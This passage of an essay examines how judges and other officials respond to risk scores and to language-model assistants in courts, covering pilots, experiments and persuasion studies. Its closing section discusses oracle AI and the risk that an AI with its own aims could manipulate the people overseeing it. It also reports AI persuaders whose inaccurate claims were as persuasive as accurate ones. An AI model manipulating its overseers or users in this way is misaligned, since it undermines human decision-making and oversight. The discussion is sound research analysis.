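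People with automation bias fail to override wrong scores. To override one, a worker needs evidence that did not come from the score, such as what the caller said about the child, and Green and Chen's laboratory participants had almost no such evidence.

The finding on race seems to contradict the results from New York, where judges' overrides opened a gap between Black and white defendants. But the effect of overrides on a racial gap depends on the tool as well as the staff. Suppose two child-welfare offices each end up investigating 45 of 100 reports about Black children and 35 of 100 about white children:

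| | Tool's advice: Black children | Tool's advice: white children | Final decisions | Effect of overrides on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | Investigate 60 | Investigate 40 | 45 and 35 | Narrows from 20 points to 10 |
| Office B | Investigate 40 | Investigate 40 | 45 and 35 | Widens from 0 points to 10 |

Both offices conduct the same number of investigations for each group, but overrides reduce disparity in one and create it in the other. New York is closer to Office B, because its tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for each group. The workers Cheng and colleagues studied were closer to Office A, because they narrowed a gap in the algorithm's output. This difference alone could explain the opposite findings, even if judges and caseworkers were equally fair.

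A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, either. Dropping a report may spare a family a needless investigation or leave a child in danger, and the agency may never learn which if it doesn't visit the home.

### Independence, workload and blame

Independence explains less of the difference between judges and other officials than one might expect. ICE's officers had little independence, but they rejected most of the tool's advice to release people. They followed it closely only when it recommended detention, which their managers also increasingly wanted. Officials with little independence may be deferring to their agency, and the tool may be one way the agency tells them what it wants.

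| Officials | Check on their decisions | Cost of an override | Response to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Appeal courts and, in some places, voters | Often nothing, or a few words | Varies widely between judges |
| ICE officers | Supervisors, who can reverse a release | Possible reversal | Rejected most advice to release, almost none to detain |
| Spanish police | National protocol | More protection work when they raise a level | Kept the level in 95% of cases in a 2014 study |
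| Virginia pretrial officers | State review of override rates | Written explanation | Varies between officers |

The evidence is strongest for supervision, because Hausman could observe supervisors reversing releases. But supervision doesn't produce uniform behavior. One pretrial officer in Virginia overrode so many recommendations that the state questioned him. He told Riley that he was never punished but knew his compliance was "reviewed from time to time". An officer in a neighboring jurisdiction with the same state guidelines believed that nobody should override the tool.

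The effect of job security is mostly conjecture, because none of these studies compares officials with and without it doing the same job. The nearest evidence comes from the judges who became more likely to follow advice to detain just before an election. It suggests that officials who might lose their jobs become more cautious rather than more obedient to a tool.

Time pressure can't explain the broad differences in how often officials override tools. Bail judges often have only minutes, yet many override tools frequently. Spanish police gather information from several sources, complete a long form, and reassess active cases at intervals ranging from a week or less to 90 days, yet they seldom changed the risk level. Time pressure might still increase deference among officials who do the same job with the same tool.

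The extra work an override creates is a more plausible explanation, but these studies don't isolate its effect. A Spanish officer who raises a woman's risk level commits the police to more work, which may discourage officers from raising it in borderline cases. But an officer might also leave the level alone because it looks right.

Interviews show that fear of blame can lead officers to reject a tool's advice. One of Riley's pretrial officers would not recommend release for people charged with child sex offenses because of "the optics of the charge", even though many of them had no criminal record. In Spain, fear of blame could instead lead officers to accept the tool's advice. Critics often blame the algorithm after a killing, so an officer who kept the computed level may expect some protection, as Albright's account of shared blame would predict. Whether Spanish officers think this way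 is conjecture.

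## Whether the findings carry over to advice from language models

Nearly every tool described so far uses a fixed rule to turn a short list of facts into a score. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do much more of a judge's work. It can summarize the file, research the law, recommend a ruling with reasons, draft the order and answer follow-up questions.

### Influence before any recommendation

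Suppose a defendant asks a judge to exclude a gun that police found in a car. One officer testified that the driver agreed to the search, and another did not remember hearing this. An AI assistant condenses 200 pages into two and writes that "officers testified that the driver consented". A judge who reads only the summary sees no conflict and allows the gun into evidence. Because the assistant made no recommendation, the judge has nothing to override, and no one can calculate how often judges agree with it. The judge also can't tell from the summary what it left out, whereas a PSA report lists its nine inputs.

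Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, notes that American police departments are beginning to use AI to draft incident reports from body-camera audio. In a court like Utah's, where the judge decides from the officer's written account, a language model that drafted the account could influence the decision even if the judge never used one.

A point score gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, but a language model may not. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found modest signs that models could reduce some human biases, but also large differences between models and between runs of the same model. Lawyers may also be able to sway a language model with a better brief, which they can't do with a PSA score. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with 20 model configurations in the role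 of judge, and cites earlier findings that a model's size and reasoning affect how easily arguments persuade it.

A model's drafts may also reflect different priorities from the judge's. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not, though it had influenced the human judges. A judge who adopted such drafts might become less merciful without deciding to. But GPT-4o is an old model by now. It also decided the appeal alone, so, as with Llama 3 in the Dane County bail cases, the experiment doesn't show how a judge would respond to its advice.

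Courts that rely on written reasons as a safeguard face a further problem, because a language model can draft those reasons. *Loomis* requires judges to name factors other than the risk score that support the sentence. If a language model writes that explanation, an appeal court would be reviewing reasons that the judge may have only skimmed.

On the other hand, a judge can question a language model, for example by asking for the best argument against a draft or for every passage that mentions consent. Judges working without one often don't read the whole file carefully either. A federal judge writing in Judicature describes struggling to find exhibits and testimony with the court's keyword search, which returned too much and also missed things. An assistant that finds the second officer's testimony gives the judge more control over the decision.

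### Assistants and rules in today's courts

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot of Learned Hand, an AI assistant for judges that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research the law, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The tool can imitate a judge's writing style, and its maker says it checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are trying it for research memos but not for tentative rulings.

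The Los Angeles contract also allows its use in criminal cases, for motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after conviction. The court has not begun using it for either. A court spokesperson told CalMatters, whose article LAist republished, that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, though the contract permits its use in live cases.

Both supporters and critics compare the assistant to a law clerk. The court's chief spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that clerks have long helped with drafting without replacing the judge (KFI AM 640, *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, 2026). The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, replied that a clerk's tentative view "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet formed one. A judge outside the pilot worried that even a rejected draft becomes "your reference point". This worry is closer to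 anchoring than to McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, in which a judge is reluctant to depart from advice in case doing so turns out badly.

But a clerk usually works for one judge, while court systems in ten states use Learned Hand. An update to its models could change drafts in many courtrooms at once, much as ICE's software change shifted decisions across the agency.

The Los Angeles court says it evaluates the assistant by the standards it applies to clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. These standards measure the quality of the draft but not its effect on the judge. Testing the assistant on decided motions could show how often its drafts match the rulings of judges who never saw them. To measure influence, the court would also need to give judges the draft in a random half of new cases, and it could ask some of those judges to record a tentative view before reading it.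 *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure testing space under the judiciary's control, which would be a good place to run this experiment.

American federal judges report using AI more often for research than for decisions. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Among the users, 30 percent used it most often for legal research and fewer than 5 percent to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. With about 70 users in the sample, that is at most three judges. Heavy users may also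 have been more or less willing to reply than other judges. The survey's categories separate research from deciding, although the choice of which precedents a judge reads can settle a case.

Courts have responded with rules that reserve the decision for a human. In April 2025, Pakistan's Supreme Court approved AI for research and drafting but called for guidelines ensuring that courts use it "only as a facilitative tool", according to Daily Times. The court also warned of automation bias, according to a policy brief from the Islamabad Policy Research Institute (IPRI, 2025). California's Judicial Council requires courts to adopt a policy before using generative AI. Los Angeles judges must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

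These rules protect judges' formal authority, which judges using risk scores already had. A judge who must edit a draft has to open it, but can improve the wording without reconsidering the result. The disclosure policies in Los Angeles and Riverside apply only to documents written entirely with generative AI. A judge who edits a draft, as Los Angeles requires, may therefore never have to tell the parties that AI was used.

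Fear of blame could make judges more careful with these assistants than with risk scores. Kentucky's recommendations came from the legislature, which could take some of the criticism for a bad release. A judge who relies on a draft from a company's assistant doesn't have that protection. LAist reports that the US Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors. The judges took the blame, as Elish's account of moral crumple zones would predict.

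### Experiments with judges and lawyers

The largest experiment on judges and language models also took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that helped judges research the law and draft judgments. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 Pakistani judicial opinions and statutes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training.

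Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that, with suitable training, judges who had an AI assistant resolved 6.3 percent more cases, and their judgments did not become noticeably worse. Judges who received the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, so some of them may not have known how to use one.

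A rise in output is weak evidence of who was in control. The assistant could have saved typing time without changing any result, or it could have changed who won in many cases while keeping the judgments well written. Random assignment lets researchers distinguish these possibilities by comparing results across the groups, such as how often plaintiffs won. But equal rates would not rule out changes in individual cases that offset each other, as they did with signature bonds in Dane County. The judges had also volunteered, and they had heavy backlogs and no support staff, so an American judge with two clerks might use the assistant quite differently.

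People who say they want a tool may still not use it. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Megan Stevenson, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client was likely to receive (*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, 2026). The predictions could help them advise clients on whether to accept a plea offer. The defenders had expressed strong interest, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

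Interviews and a prediction quiz pointed to several reasons. The defenders were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted a prediction that left out things they knew about the case, even when it was more accurate than their own. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also made some defenders less willing to trust it. Pennsylvania's judges ignored their sentencing tool for partly similar reasons, though that tool offered them far less.

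The defenders' software was a statistical predictor, which adds a step to a lawyer's day. Lawyers may be more willing to adopt a language model that saves them work by drafting motions. The objection about missing information may also weaken if the lawyer can give the model the whole file. But when Stammbach and Henderson (2026) interviewed 17 public defenders for *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, they heard concerns about hallucination, where a model invents facts or cases.

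Advice can also change what people do without changing what they understand. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) studied about 4,000 Americans, some of whom were randomly assigned to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. This resembles Albright's finding that a recommendation affects bail decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about risk. But households aren't trained to weigh advice or required to give reasons for their decisions, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size for judges.

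### How well language models persuade

Unlike a risk score, a language model can argue with a judge who disagrees with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in text conversations, mostly about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

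| Persuader | Average words per reply | Shift in views, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. That advantage seems to have come from making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

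This suggests that a long, fluent memo may convince a judge partly by its volume. But the participants were members of the public who heard one side and had nothing at stake. A judge normally hears from both sides, can check the citations and has practice in resisting advocates. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, and no court would knowingly do that.

The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later. That is more reassuring for elections than for courts, because a judge may sign an order the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

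Covert persuasion has been much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

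This counts against the fear that an assistant could easily change its users' opinions through small hints. However, people may seldom discuss an economic policy with a chatbot, whereas an AI court assistant discusses the question the judge must decide. A draft ruling is also an open argument for a result, so it is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of hints.

Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not protect them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot encouraged shoppers to choose sponsored products. When the researchers labeled those products and warned shoppers in advance, 55.5 percent still chose one, compared with about 61 percent without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The result may not apply to judges, since shoppers who don't mind buying a sponsored product have little reason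 to resist, but it doesn't support the *Loomis* court's faith in written warnings.

Conversation may make people less resistant to advice in another way. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it, and it persuaded them more. Watamura and colleagues found no such difference when laypeople read a sentencing opinion from a human judge or an AI. The results are compatible if the effect depends on how much people argue back, since readers of a fixed opinion can't do so.

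Better instructions to the model would help with some of this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models told to promote a conspiracy theory became far less effective when also told to give only accurate information. But a memo containing only accurate statements can still steer a judge if it leaves out those that favor the other side.

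### The proposal to confine AI to answering questions

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar division of labor for systems far more capable than a bail tool. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, analyzed "oracle AI", a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. People would decide how to use the answers. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but could still be dangerous, partly because it might manipulate its users.

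Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with explicit degrees of uncertainty, and its designers would try to give it no goals of its own. The design goes further than an oracle because it aims to remove the system's reasons for steering people as well as its ability to act.

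The main objection is that an AI that can't act might persuade people to act for it. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, but he sees no evidence so far that the persuasive power found in experiments has carried over to the real world.

Evidence from courts and other agencies addresses one part of this dispute. Advice can change outcomes even when a person makes the final decision, as when ICE's releases roughly halved after a software update. People can also ignore advice, as Pennsylvania's judges and the public defenders did with their tools. People overseeing an oracle would face the selective labels problem. If it advised against a plan and they dropped it, they would never learn whether the advice was wrong.

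The evidence is much less informative about deliberate manipulation. The PSA adds up points and cannot choose its output to get a particular reaction from a judge. The nearest parallels involve people, such as the Virginia pretrial officer who changed a defendant's answers to see where the score would fall. A capable oracle with aims of its own could tailor every answer to its reader, and no court has tested how well judges would resist that. Court evidence covers how people respond to advice, so it also can't show whether Bengio's design would work, which depends on whether engineers can build a capable system without goals.
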